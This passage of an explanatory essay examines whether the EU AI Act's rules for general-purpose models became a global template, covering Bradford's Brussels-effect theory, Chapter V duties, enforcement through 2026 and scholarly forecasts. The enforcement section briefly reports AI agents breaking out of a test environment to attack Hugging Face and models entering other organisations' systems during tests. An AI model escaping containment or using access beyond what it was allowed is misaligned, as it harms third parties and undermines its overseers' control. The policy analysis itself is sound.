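# The Brussels effect and frontier AI: whether the EU's rules for general-purpose models became the global template

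## The EU rules for general-purpose AI models and the Brussels effect

The Brussels effect is the spread of European Union rules beyond the EU without a treaty or coercion. Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, coined the term. The best-known example is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, which changed company practices and legislation far outside Europe. When the EU adopted its Artificial Intelligence Act in June 2024, many officials and scholars expected it to have a similar effect.

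The Act covers uses of AI ranging from social scoring to software that sorts job applicants. One chapter deals with general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, which can do many kinds of task and which companies can build into many products. Whether that chapter became a global template is a narrower question than whether the whole Act did. It is also easier to answer, because the chapter is short and its provisions can be compared with foreign laws one by one.

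### How EU rules spread

Bradford (2012), in *The Brussels Effect*, argued that the EU had a large and underestimated power to export its standards without international institutions or the cooperation of other nations. The literature distinguishes a de facto effect, in which companies apply EU rules outside the EU because one global practice is cheaper than two, from a de jure effect, in which other governments write EU-like rules into their own law. Patrin (2021), in *Anu Bradford, The Brussels Effect*, a review of Bradford's 2020 book, recalls contributing to this process as a consultant in Brussels, when she travelled regularly to Japan to brief manufacturers on new EU legislation. She did not suspect at the time that this was part of anything larger.

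Companies that adopt the EU rules can also lead other countries to legislate. Almada (2025), in *Will the EU AI Act Shape Global Regulation?*, points to lobbying by businesses that operate both inside and outside the EU. A business that follows the EU rules everywhere has a reason to want them in its home country's law, since its domestic competitors would then bear the same costs. Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, describe other ways a foreign law can come to resemble the EU's. A government may think the EU text is good, or the EU may promote its text in international negotiations or reward adoption, for instance through trade rules.

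A Brussels effect occurs when a company follows EU rules outside the EU even though local law does not require it to. An American company that follows the AI Act for the model it offers in France is doing what the law requires of anyone who sells there, but if it treats its customers in Brazil the same way without a Brazilian law requiring it, that is a Brussels effect.

Bradford's theory names five conditions under which this should happen:

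1. The EU market is large enough that companies would rather comply than leave.
2. The EU has the regulatory capacity to write demanding rules and enforce them.
3. The rules are strict, so that a company that meets them will usually meet other countries' rules as well. Where EU law is no stricter than foreign law on any point, it has nothing to change abroad.
4. The target of the rules is inelastic. Capital can leave when regulation becomes burdensome, but consumers mostly stay where they live, and a company that wants them has to accept the local rules. Siegmann and Anderljung put this in terms of demand: if compliance makes a product dearer or worse and customers turn away, the EU market shrinks and so does the reason to comply.
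5. The product is indivisible, which means that the company cannot cheaply make one version for Europe and another for everyone else.

The fifth condition, indivisibility, is the most important because only it explains why a company would keep complying outside Europe. A large market and a capable regulator explain why it complies within Europe. According to Siegmann and Anderljung, software can become indivisible when a rule affects a fundamental feature. The developer then has to split the product early in its development and maintain two technology stacks, so it may well be cheaper to release the compliant version everywhere.

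The GDPR, which has applied since May 2018, met all five conditions reasonably well. Companies with European users did not want to give them up and could not move them to another jurisdiction. Data-protection authorities could fine a company up to 4% of its worldwide turnover, and the rules on consent and storage were stricter than those of most other countries. On indivisibility, *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) relays Christoph's argument that firms had to rebuild their data pipelines, consent management and storage, and then had no economic reason to run a weaker parallel system elsewhere.

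The GDPR also gave foreign governments an incentive that the pure theory of the Brussels effect leaves out. It restricts transfers of personal data to countries without adequate protection, so governments that wanted easy data flows with Europe had a reason to pass similar laws. The AI Act's chapter on models has no such clause, so foreign legislatures don't have that incentive to copy it.

Christoph doubts that indivisibility carries over to AI. A developer can sell the same trained model in every market, giving European customers full documentation and everyone else the minimum. This costs little because the model is already built. He makes an exception for the most capable general-purpose models, where a duty to reduce risk may eventually force changes to the model itself. On this argument, how strict a duty is matters less than whether it affects the model or only its documentation, and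 the AI Act has duties of both kinds.

### What the Act requires of model developers

The European Commission's original 2021 proposal regulated uses of AI and had no separate class for models. In 2022, Siegmann and Anderljung noted that lawmakers might add one. Lawmakers did, and Chapter V of the final Act covers general-purpose AI models. Five features of these rules could spread to other countries: a separate legal class for these models, documentation and copyright duties, an upper tier for the most powerful models, binding safety duties on their developers, and a regulator that can fine foreign companies.

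Article 3(63) of the Act (as reproduced in AGORA, an online archive of AI legislation) defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be integrated into a variety of downstream systems. Such models are typically trained on a large amount of data with self-supervision, but they need not be. The definition excludes models that a developer uses for research, development or prototyping before placing them on the market. It is based on what a model can do, whereas most of the Act is based on what people use a system for. Schwab and colleagues trace general-purpose AI as a regulatory concept to this Act, so the term's appearance in a foreign statute is a useful sign of possible EU influence.

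Every developer of such a model (the Act's word is "provider") has duties under Article 53:

- It must write technical documentation of the model, covering how it trained and tested the model and with what results, keep it up to date, and hand it to the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body for AI, on request.
- It must give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its capabilities and limits.
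- It must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including a way to detect and respect the reservations of rights holders who do not want their works mined for data.
- It must publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the content used for training.

Developers who release a model under a free and open-source licence, with its weights public, are exempt from the first two duties unless the model is in the upper tier.

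The Act's recitals (the explanatory paragraphs before the articles) apply the copyright duty to any developer that places a model on the EU market, wherever the training took place. A company trains a model once, usually outside Europe, so a policy on what its crawler may collect is hard to confine to European customers. The documentation duties are easier to limit to Europe, because a company can send a file to one regulator or group of clients and withhold it from others.

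Article 51 creates the upper tier, "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". In the consolidated version in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, a model belongs there if it has "high impact capabilities", as shown by appropriate technical tools and benchmarks, or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The law presumes such capabilities when the cumulative computation used for training exceeds 10^25 floating-point operations. A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is a single arithmetic step on a decimal number, and training compute is the total of these steps. (The EU was not the first to draw a line in compute; an American executive order of 2023 had already done so.)

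The legal test is therefore capability, and compute is a proxy for it. A developer whose model meets the condition must notify the Commission within two weeks, but may argue that the model exceptionally poses no systemic risk. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, either on its own initiative or after an alert from its panel of scientific experts. Hannes Snellman's *Chapter V*, a law firm's edition of the articles with their recitals, lists criteria for that decision, including the size and quality of the training data, the number of business and end users, and the model's autonomy and access to tools. The Commission can also change the threshold as hardware and algorithms improve.

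Few companies are in this tier, and few of those are European. In *The EU AI Act's Costs to American Innovation*, a critical article for a Washington think tank, Nagrath (2026) cites the research group Epoch AI, which counted 12 developers with models likely above 10^25 FLOP, seven of them American and one European. Nagrath objects that the burden falls on American firms. The figures also matter for the Brussels effect because they mean that nearly every company under the strictest duties has most of its customers outside the EU and must decide how to treat them.

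Article 55 sets additional duties for developers of systemic-risk models. They must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. They must assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level, including those from the model's development, sale and use. They must track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay, along with possible corrective measures. They must also protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists the relevant dangers: models that help someone cause a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear disaster, escape human control, are used in cyberattacks, harmfully manipulate people, or endanger fundamental rights. The Act does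 not require a licence before release or specify what level of risk is too high.

Foreign developers cannot avoid all this by having no office in Europe. Before placing a model on the EU market they must appoint an authorised representative in the EU, as Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports. The representative checks that the technical documentation exists, keeps a copy and answers to the AI Office. (Open-source models below the upper tier are again exempt.)

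Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Refusing a request for information is itself a ground for a fine. The 7% maximum that Nagrath cites applies to the Act's prohibited practices, not to its rules for models. On Nagrath's figures, Microsoft's revenue of $281.7 billion in fiscal 2025 would make its maximum fine about $8.5 billion, compared with a projected $13 billion a year from its entire AI business.

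### The Code of Practice

Much of Article 55 is abstract, requiring "state of the art" evaluation and "adequate" security without specifying what these are. The Code of Practice, a voluntary document of July 2025, sets out concrete measures for meeting these requirements. Its three chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security, and the last applies only to systemic-risk models. A developer that signs the Code commits, for example, to write a safety framework that states in advance which levels of risk it will accept, and to send the AI Office a report on each systemic-risk model.

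The Code binds only the developers who sign it, because the Act makes it one of several ways to show compliance. Under Article 55(2), which Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models* reproduces, developers "may rely on codes of practice" until the EU publishes a harmonised standard, a technical norm that gives those who follow it a legal presumption of conformity. Developers who follow neither a code nor a standard must show "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission assesses. Not every large developer signed the Code. Declining to sign is not an offence, but the duties in Articles 53 and 55 still apply, and the developer has to make its own case that it meets them.

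The line between the Act and the Code is less sharp in practice than in law. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model developers before the AI Office, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office expects companies either to sign the Code or to comply with its three chapters in another way. That makes the Code the standard for non-signatories too. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, has also called the use of external experts to test very capable models an obligation under the Act. Article 55 requires evaluation but does not say that outsiders must do it; the detailed commitment to independent evaluators is in the Code.

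The Code also bears on indivisibility. Schwab and colleagues weigh Christoph's doubts against Iradukunda's argument that the Code's safety measures apply to the whole model rather than to the products built from it, so customising models for each market would cost more than applying the Code everywhere. If that is right, companies could carry the Code into other markets even where the paperwork does not spread.

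### Enforcement up to December 2026

The duties on developers have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not investigate, order corrective measures or impose fines until 2 August 2026 (Soares, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, 2026). Companies that complied during the first year therefore did not do so because a fine was imminent. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply (WSGR Data Advisor, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026).

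The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that entered into force in July 2026, left the core of the model rules unchanged. The consolidated text of Article 51 shows no amendments, and Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explained, while the package was still under negotiation, that the proposed delay did not directly affect the powers over model developers. The Omnibus did postpone the Act's high-risk rules, which cover uses such as hiring or credit scoring. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027, and 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products.

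The Commission prepared its procedures just before its powers began. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, an implementing regulation in force since 10 August 2026 sets out how developers must give access to a model for evaluation, how the Commission selects independent experts, and how it runs proceedings that may end in a fine.

The first formal requests for information followed within the month. Mätzler dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. Virkkunen made them public on LinkedIn that weekend, so the letters themselves probably date from 24 August. One set went to developers of the most advanced models and covered security, independent evaluation and monitoring after release. Another went to more than 30 companies that had neither published a summary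 of their training content nor joined the AI Office's informal talks on compliance.

In July 2026, agents running on OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic then disclosed that its models had entered the systems of three organisations during tests. Both companies voluntarily gave documents to the AI Office. Constantin (2026) writes in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, citing Euronews, that the office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests. On 9 October, the Commission convened a special meeting of its scientific panel to discuss loss-of-control incidents.

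It is unclear whether the Act covers such incidents. Lawyers point to its exemption for research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* reports a Commission official's contrary view that the Act can apply once a model escapes its test environment and affects the EU market, and notes that the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions. The text offers support for both views. Article 55 lists development among the sources of risk that a developer must assess, but the definition in Article 3(63) excludes models still in development. No court has ruled on the question, and a foreign legislature that copied the EU's definition would face the same uncertainty.

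The office's size is a further limit, directly relevant to Bradford's condition of regulatory capacity. Before the powers took effect, Agence Europe reported in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* that 40 staff were working on AI safety. Lawfare cites a report by the group Pour Demain that recommended at least 160 people by 2030 just to supervise models.

On 6 November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about how many incidents there had been and which of them had happened in Europe. Virkkunen told journalists in Lisbon that the companies had reported incidents as the Act requires, but that the Commission had learned of some from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). She said that requests for information always come first and that investigations were possible. By early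 December the Commission had not announced any finding of a breach or any fine under the model rules.

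## What forecasters expected of the AI Act abroad

### A "GDPR for AI"

The hope that EU rules on AI would spread predates the rules. In 2019, two years before the Commission proposed the AI Act, German chancellor Angela Merkel and incoming Commission president Ursula von der Leyen both called for a GDPR for AI, as Siegmann and Anderljung recount. Merkel spoke at the G20, and von der Leyen spoke in the European Parliament on 27 November as she presented her commissioners.

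The phrase could mean a law as demanding as the GDPR, or one that other countries would copy as they had the GDPR. The Commission seems to have wanted both. In a February 2020 strategy paper, it noted that many countries had aligned their laws with EU data protection, and it wanted the EU to promote its model of the internet in the same way. It had also written in December 2018 that leading on AI ethics might give European businesses a competitive advantage. *The EU AI Act will have global impact*, written by Alex Engler for the Brookings think tank in June 2022, says EU lawmakers cited the Brussels effect as a reason to pass the Act quickly.

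The Council, which represents the governments of the member states, was still making the claim when it approved the Act's final text in spring 2024, announcing that the law "can set a global standard for AI regulation". *Brussels effect or experimentalism?* (Crum, 2025) quotes this as typical self-congratulation. Bradford was only a little more cautious in her 2023 book *Digital Empires*, where she wrote that AI "may well be the next frontier of the Brussels Effect". She expected democracies to favour the EU's rights-based approach to digital regulation over the American market-driven one. Crum points out that she finished the book before the Act was final, and that it never mentions ChatGPT or any other large language model.

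Statements like these are hard to prove wrong, because the politicians said only that the law "can" set a global standard, without specifying which provisions would spread, to which countries or by when. But they compared it to the GDPR, which is a demanding standard. Siegmann and Anderljung report that 13 countries adopted data-privacy laws in 2019 and 2020 and another 13 updated theirs, and that the GDPR influenced almost all of them. They also cite a 2019 Princeton thesis which found that 58% of popular websites gave American users both the right to have their data erased and the right to take it elsewhere.

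Even the GDPR did not lead every company to apply the same privacy terms worldwide. When WhatsApp made its users accept a new privacy policy in January 2021, some of the most criticised parts applied only outside Europe. Siegmann and Anderljung also doubted that the GDPR was a good guide to AI, because they thought its effect on companies owed a lot to peculiarities of data protection, such as the law's wide reach over foreign companies and the cost of handling Europeans' data separately.

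### Siegmann and Anderljung's forecast of August 2022

The most detailed forecast came from Siegmann, then a fellow in economics at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, and Anderljung, then head of policy at the Centre for the Governance of AI. They defined the Brussels effect broadly, counting any spread of EU rules abroad, even if it was partial or market forces had not caused it.

They concluded, "tentatively", that parts of the Act were likely to spread both by the company route (the de facto effect) and by the legislative route (the de jure effect). They gave no percentages, only words ranging from "likely not" to "likely". For the Commission's 2021 proposal, their judgements were these:

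| Part of the 2021 proposal | Company route | Legislative route |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on manipulative techniques | Perhaps, if recommendation algorithms count as manipulative and need basic changes | Unclear |
| Bans on social scoring and on live biometric identification by police | Likely not | Unclear |
| High-risk rules: medical devices, toys, machinery | Likely, where the requirements are new | Might spread |
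| High-risk rules: regional and government uses, such as policing and credit scoring | Likely not | Might spread |
| High-risk rules: hiring, firing and allocating tasks | Plausibly | Might spread |
| High-risk rules: remote biometrics and legal technology | Perhaps | Might spread |
| High-risk rules: general AI systems and foundation models | Likely for some | Might spread |
| Duty to disclose chatbots and synthetic content | Likely for some | Unclear, partly because California already had a similar law |

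The "might" in the last column is weaker than the main conclusion, although Siegmann and Anderljung added that foreign adoption of the high-risk requirements could plausibly be the Act's most important effect.

The company column is based on a comparison of profits. A company that has already built a version of its product that complies with EU law will sell that version elsewhere if the revenue, minus any extra compliance cost per sale, exceeds what a separate version would earn after the cost of building and maintaining it. The fixed costs of complying with EU law don't affect the comparison, because the company has already paid them to stay in Europe.

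This is why Siegmann and Anderljung rated a Brussels effect more likely for medical devices. Their makers tend to sell one design worldwide, and a second design could mean repeating expensive safety studies. Credit scoring was rated less likely because national or regional companies do most of it. The effect also depends on companies finding the European market worth the trouble of complying, and Siegmann and Anderljung could estimate the EU's share of global AI spending only roughly, at between 5% and 20%.

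They also thought the duties on documentation, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity were "reasonably likely" to spread. Once a company had written documentation for Europe, they reasoned, it would lose little by offering it to everyone, since some customers would appreciate it and few would object. (Christoph later assumed the opposite, that developers would give non-European customers the minimum.) They were less sure about the rules on training data. If regulators read these as requiring European data for European products, companies would have to split their products by region, and the EU would have undermined its own influence.

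The forecast most relevant to frontier AI concerned general AI systems and foundation models, which are pre-trained systems that developers can turn into a wide range of products. In their summary, Siegmann and Anderljung said only that such models "may also" see a Brussels effect through companies. They thought this depended on how large the market for high-risk uses became, whether the Act would cover these models, and whether compliance would require changes as early as pre-training.

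The second of these was still under negotiation. In November 2021 the Slovenian presidency of the Council suggested treating general systems as high-risk only if their developers explicitly intended them for high-risk uses. In May 2022 the French presidency instead proposed applying some of the high-risk duties to any general system that others might use for such purposes. Siegmann and Anderljung thought a Brussels effect was plausible for some general systems from large companies if something like the French text became law.

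They also considered what would happen without any such law. A business wanting to build a hiring tool on GPT-3, OpenAI's language model at the time, would need to document how the model had been trained, and it might write that into its contract with OpenAI. Compliance might also improve a developer's reputation, or the developer might want to sell hiring tools itself. But a developer could avoid the problem by forbidding high-risk uses, and OpenAI's guidelines for GPT-3 did forbid using it to decide who gets credit, a job or housing. A customer might also be able to make a model compliant by fine-tuning it (training it a little further on data for the task), in which case the developer would not need to change anything.

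In all of these cases, the rules that reach the model are rules for hiring tools and similar applications. The forecast does not cover the compute threshold, the duty to assess systemic risks or the reporting of serious incidents to the AI Office, because these were not in the drafts. Reading "likely for some" as a prediction about Chapter V of the final Act therefore extends the forecast to rules it did not cover. The reasoning about costs may also apply to those rules, but the stated likelihood does not.

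### Four channels into foreign law

For the legislative route, Siegmann and Anderljung distinguished four channels, and they did not think them equally promising.

Siegmann and Anderljung expected most from what they called the blueprint channel, in which a government adopts EU rules because it believes they will serve its own aims. The government may have seen the rules work in Europe, or it may trust the EU's drafting enough to copy it before any results are in. Either is more likely if the government already worries about the same problem, if the EU legislates first, and if the EU advertises its law. They thought the last two conditions were likely to be met for AI. There was also a partial precedent, since the ethics guidelines that an EU expert group published in 2019 had influenced the OECD's AI principles, which 42 countries signed. New Zealand's AI principles acknowledged the same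 guidelines as a source. In Brazil, the legislator in charge of an AI bill in the lower house named the EU's efforts as the main inspiration, although the bill left far more to existing sectoral regulators. These countries and the OECD had borrowed language and principles, and Siegmann and Anderljung said it remained to be seen whether similar laws would follow.

The multilateral channel runs through international bodies and negotiations. The EU has long had influence in the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), partly because its own standard-setting is more centralised than the American system. In 2021 it also set up a Trade and Technology Council with the United States, which included a working group on standards. But the American and Chinese governments had begun to treat AI standards as a matter of national security and were putting more effort into them. The EU's strictness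 could also reduce its influence, since a participant with an extreme position tends to lose when the majority decides.

In the third channel, companies that already follow EU rules lobby for the same rules at home. This is plausible, but Siegmann and Anderljung found only one reported case involving an EU rule. Companies subject to the EU's environmental auditing scheme, EMAS, allied with environmental groups to spread it, and in 1996 the ISO adopted a standard copied from it. Californian rules, such as those on car emissions, have spread this way more often. Executives of Apple, Microsoft and Google's parent company Alphabet had called for an American law like the GDPR, but Siegmann and Anderljung could not tell how much the companies had actually lobbied for one.

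The last channel is conditionality, in which the EU attaches conditions to trade, as the GDPR does to transfers of personal data. The forecasters called this "currently implausible" for AI because they thought the Act was unlikely to contain such a clause. They were right about the clause, at least for the chapter on models.

The forecast differed by route for the United States and China, the two countries with the leading AI companies. American companies sell heavily in Europe, so the company route was more likely to reach the United States. China's dominant technology companies mostly stay at home, and those that go abroad, like TikTok's owner ByteDance, already run separate products. On the legislative route, Siegmann and Anderljung thought China was more likely to copy the EU. It had borrowed from EU rules on data protection, chemicals, toy safety and mergers, and a former vice minister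 of commerce had credited European competition law as a source for China's antimonopoly law. Even so, the two forecasters expected China not to copy restrictions on the state's own use of AI, and thought it had less left to borrow because by 2022 it had adopted its own rules for recommendation algorithms and drafted rules for deepfakes.

Few EU laws had ever influenced US federal legislation. Forecasters thought the AI Act's best chance of influencing US law was through the states, particularly California, which already had a privacy law resembling the GDPR. If enough states passed EU-like AI laws, companies that had opposed those laws might ask Congress for a similar national one.

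Forecasters thought it unlikely that American rules would spread instead (a "Washington effect"), because they did not expect the United States to pass stricter rules than the EU. They gave a "Beijing effect" some chance among governments that shared the Chinese Communist Party's regulatory goals. They made one exception for an American rule, California's 2018 law requiring chatbots to identify themselves. If other countries adopted this requirement, which is also in the AI Act, the forecasters said California should get the credit.

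### Engler's more limited effect

Two months earlier, Engler had reached what looks like the opposite conclusion. The Act would have global impact but only a limited Brussels effect, and Europe alone would not set a comprehensive international standard. He went through three groups of provisions:

- For AI in products that EU safety law already covers, he expected a clear effect, since manufacturers prefer one production line to two. Foreign companies, governments and international standards bodies would, however, have a say in the detailed standards.
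- For AI in services such as hiring, the effect would depend on the product. LinkedIn is one connected platform, so changes to its algorithms would probably apply everywhere. A developer that builds separate hiring models for separate clients could follow the Act for the European ones and pick and choose elsewhere.
- For chatbots, he expected most websites to adopt disclosure worldwide, because adding a notice is trivial. He also thought this would matter little.

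Although Engler stressed that predicting how companies will react is risky, his predictions for individual provisions are close to Siegmann and Anderljung's. Both papers predict a Brussels effect for regulated products and large platforms, and little effect for locally built systems. Siegmann and Anderljung were less confident than Engler that chatbot notices would spread abroad. They agreed that a notice costs almost nothing, but observed that showing it only to Europeans costs almost nothing too.

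Much of the remaining disagreement is over what "Brussels effect" means. Engler, writing for Brookings, counts only what the EU can bring about on its own, through the appeal of a market of 450 million consumers. If another government likes the Act and writes a similar law, Engler regards that as inspiration and leaves it out. Siegmann and Anderljung treat such imitation as the main channel of the legislative effect. Both forecasts could therefore be right about the same foreign law. Anyone who scores them has to use each author's own definition, or the result will depend on which definition the scorer prefers.

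Engler's most general argument is that software is easier to vary between markets than a factory process, since a company can change code for one country without building a second conveyor belt. He did not discuss general-purpose models, so he had no reason to ask whether this also applies to a model that took months and a fortune to train. In a shorter version, Brookings' *The limited global impact of the EU AI Act*, he advised the EU to be more open to other democracies' views, or it might find itself "alone at the finish line" of its race to regulate.

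OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, five months after Engler's paper and three months after Siegmann and Anderljung's. According to Crum, the release led lawmakers to add a separate category for general-purpose models. The two most cited forecasts therefore concern a version of the Act without the category that now covers frontier developers.

### Forecasts that did cover the model rules

The political deal of December 2023 produced a text that included the model rules, so forecasters could now assess them. In February, Almada and Radu (2024) wrote in *The Brussels Side-Effect* that the Act would probably set a worldwide standard, but only for general-purpose systems and high-risk uses, and only where the market met the conditions of Bradford's theory.

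The rules for systemic-risk models met those conditions unusually well. At the time, Almada and Radu considered them stricter than other jurisdictions' rules. They are also hard to escape, because a compute threshold or a Commission decision determines whether they apply to a model, whereas the developer of a high-risk system can sometimes declare that its product isn't high-risk. Only a few companies can afford to train the largest models, and everyone else builds on them. A small company cannot produce a European edition of a model it rents, and even a large developer might find separate infrastructure for Europe too expensive.

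This argument rests on the structure of the market. No developer yet had to comply, so Almada and Radu had no behaviour to observe. They also limited their point about strictness to a date by writing "as of February 2024". If another jurisdiction passed stricter duties for the same developers, that part of the argument would fail.

Unlike the politicians, Almada and Radu did not think the Act's success abroad would be good news. The EU has limited powers to legislate on fundamental rights, so it built the Act on product safety law, which measures a risk by multiplying the probability of an event by its severity. That formula works for injuries but works badly for harms to democracy, or for practices that do little damage each time but a lot in total. If companies everywhere treated compliance with the Act as sufficient, they would neglect whatever the formula misses. Almada and Radu thought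 foreign legislation was less likely to cause this problem, since most countries are free to protect rights directly. But governments short of technical expertise might copy the EU's text, including its gaps.

They predict both that the rules will spread and that the spread will do harm, and one prediction could be true without the other. The harm they describe comes mostly from the high-risk rules. A duty to test a model for dangerous capabilities may have gaps, but adopting it in Brazil is unlikely to make a company neglect rights it would otherwise have protected.

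The Center for AI Policy, a Washington advocacy group, published the most specific forecast about American companies, *The EU AI Act and Brussels Effect*, on 13 August 2024. The group predicted that large American companies would stay in the EU and generally comply with the Act even when operating in the United States, though some smaller ones might leave. Its main reason was the cost of training. Many of the Act's requirements affect what a developer does before or during a training run, so a company that wanted a non-compliant model for its home market might have to train twice.

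The group expected developers to respect the copyright opt-out outside Europe as well, provided the EU helped to make it workable. American companies were already signing deals with media groups and seemed prepared to pay more for training data whatever the EU did. The group acknowledged that a company could save a little by confining incident tracking and cybersecurity standards to Europe, but thought the saving might not justify running two sets of procedures. The only incentive it saw for separate products, which it called "tenuous", was that a company might release elsewhere first if the required evaluations delayed its European launch.

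The concession is substantial because it covers incident reporting and cybersecurity, two of the four main duties that Article 55 sets for systemic-risk models. For these duties, the forecast rests only on inconvenience, since companies would not have to pay for a second training run. The group also used its conclusion to urge the United States to adopt its own safety legislation, arguing that without a federal law the EU would in effect regulate American companies. This advocacy is a reason to check the argument about training costs, which does not depend on the politics.

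### Doubts, and verdicts after the event

Some scholars doubted early on that anyone would want to copy the Act. Crum summarises two who wrote before it entered into force. Ugo Pagallo, of the University of Turin, argued that the Act had many ambiguities and that technology would probably overtake it. Gikay expected over-regulation to drive innovation out of Europe, leaving the EU behind in AI and an unlikely model for others. According to Anda Bologa, writing for the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA) in Washington, Pagallo also objects that the Act combines product-safety audits, fundamental-rights tests and voluntary codes in one statute. Even European lawyers struggle to interpret this combination, so a foreign regulator wanting a ready-made text would look elsewhere.

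The AI Act's complexity is a good reason to expect that nobody will copy all 113 articles. It is a weaker reason to expect that nobody will copy the rules for general-purpose models, which take up a single short chapter. A legislature could copy the definition, the threshold and the list of duties and ignore the rest. It would be harder to copy the Code of Practice and an office that can judge whether a developer's safety measures are adequate, which make the chapter work in practice.

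In his March 2025 essay, Almada expected the Act to be influential, but less so than the GDPR. He sorted the obstacles into friction and resistance. Friction included the shortage of legal and technical expertise, which might keep countries from copying the rules on general-purpose models even if they wanted to. Resistance came from those who did not want EU-style rules. Companies might lobby against such rules if they found them burdensome or could easily adapt their products to each market. Governments that cared about digital sovereignty might prefer to write their own law or follow an ally's. The EU also faced more competition as a source of templates than it had with data protection, and Almada expected more distinct approaches to emerge over the next few years.

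A year earlier, he and Radu had named general-purpose systems as one of the areas where the Act was most likely to become a global standard. The two views can be reconciled, since the earlier one is based mainly on what companies would find profitable and the later one mainly on what legislatures would do. But they cannot be quoted as a single opinion on "the Brussels effect of the AI Act".

Crum's article of August 2025 argues that "experimentalist governance", a term from Charles Sabel and Jonathan Zeitlin, describes AI regulation better than the Brussels effect does. Under experimentalist governance, several jurisdictions face the same problem without knowing which tools will work, so each tries its own, watches the others and copies selectively. Crum finds the same open-endedness inside the Act, which leaves most standards to later documents. The Act also has two systems of supervision,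 with national authorities overseeing high-risk uses and the AI Office overseeing models, as if the EU had not decided which would prove more useful. He thinks other countries are unlikely to copy this structure as a whole, though they may well adopt clear-cut parts such as the prohibitions.

He also argues that AI applications lack the network effects that kept internet platforms uniform across the world, because they plug into other products and users can swap one for another. Companies can therefore easily tailor them to each country. This argument is persuasive for software in cars or medical devices, but it applies less to the upper tier of models, which has few developers.

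The theory is also hard to test. If a country copies only the model chapter, Crum can count that as selective learning, and Siegmann and Anderljung can count it as a partial Brussels effect. Crum says the two theories are points on a spectrum, which is fair but makes either one hard to refute. His theory would gain fairly clear support if the EU changed its own model rules after watching another jurisdiction's.

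Some results were already known when Almada and Crum wrote. South Korea had passed its law in December 2024, and Almada already had a Japanese bill to consider. Both scholars said it was too early to settle the matter with evidence, and Crum calls his article an ex-ante evaluation. Their claims still count as forecasts, but they deserve little credit for predictions about countries that had already acted.

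In an article written after the South Korean law, Bologa found that the Act had inspired few others. Only Canada and Brazil had drafted similar frameworks, and both bills had stalled. She blamed complexity, the high cost of assessing a system before it reaches the market, and timing, since the EU moved ahead of talks in the G7, the OECD and the Council of Europe. The cost explanation applies to the high-risk rules. It cannot explain why a country would decline to copy the duties on developers of general-purpose models, who do not need an auditor's approval before release.

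She adds two conditional predictions. A single widely publicized failure could lead politicians to turn to the EU's text, and if a few large technology companies decided to build everything to EU specifications, their suppliers would have to meet them too. The attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face in July 2026 is a partial test of the first prediction. The 2026 survey of twenty jurisdictions by Schwab and colleagues came later still, and is evidence rather than a forecast.

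### Claims precise enough to score

Some of these claims are specific enough for later events to contradict them:

- Siegmann and Anderljung (August 2022): some developers of foundation models will follow EU requirements outside the EU, if the Act covers such models and compliance requires changes as early as pre-training.
- The same authors: China is likelier than the United States to write EU-like rules into its law, and any American copying will probably begin in the states.
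- The same authors: a Washington effect is unlikely, because the United States will not adopt stricter AI rules than the EU.
- Engler, for Brookings (June 2022): the EU will not set a comprehensive international standard by its own market power.
- Almada and Radu (February 2024): the Act will probably become a global standard at least for general-purpose systems and high-risk uses.
- Center for AI Policy (August 2024): large American companies will stay in the EU and generally follow its general-purpose model rules at home too, including the copyright opt-out.
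- Almada (March 2025): the Act will influence foreign law less than the GDPR did, and more distinct national approaches will appear.
- Crum (August 2025): other jurisdictions will not copy the Act's combination of high-risk rules and model rules as a whole, though they may take parts of it.

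## How to tell a copied rule from a shared source

Several of these forecasts concern foreign legislation, and a resemblance to EU law is not enough to confirm them. If another country requires developers to report serious incidents, its drafters may have taken the duty from Article 55 of the AI Act or from an older document that the EU's drafters had also read. Only the first case is a Brussels effect, so it matters where the EU's own rules came from.

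### Five provisions and four verdicts

Each of the five features of Chapter V that could spread has some details that are distinctively European and others that a drafter could have found elsewhere.

| Provision | Details that point to the EU text | Other possible sources |
|---|---|---|
| A separate legal class for general-purpose models | A definition based on "significant generality" and range of tasks | The "dual-use foundation models" of the 2023 US executive order; the "most advanced AI systems" of the G7's Hiroshima code |
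| An upper tier set by compute or designation | The number 10^25; the term "systemic risk"; a regulator's power to add models below the line | The US order's 10^26 threshold |
| Binding safety duties on developers | Article 55's combination of evaluation, risk mitigation, incident reports and cybersecurity | Companies' own safety frameworks; the Hiroshima code; the Seoul commitments |
| Documentation and copyright duties | A public summary of training content; a policy on rights holders' opt-outs | The country's existing copyright law |
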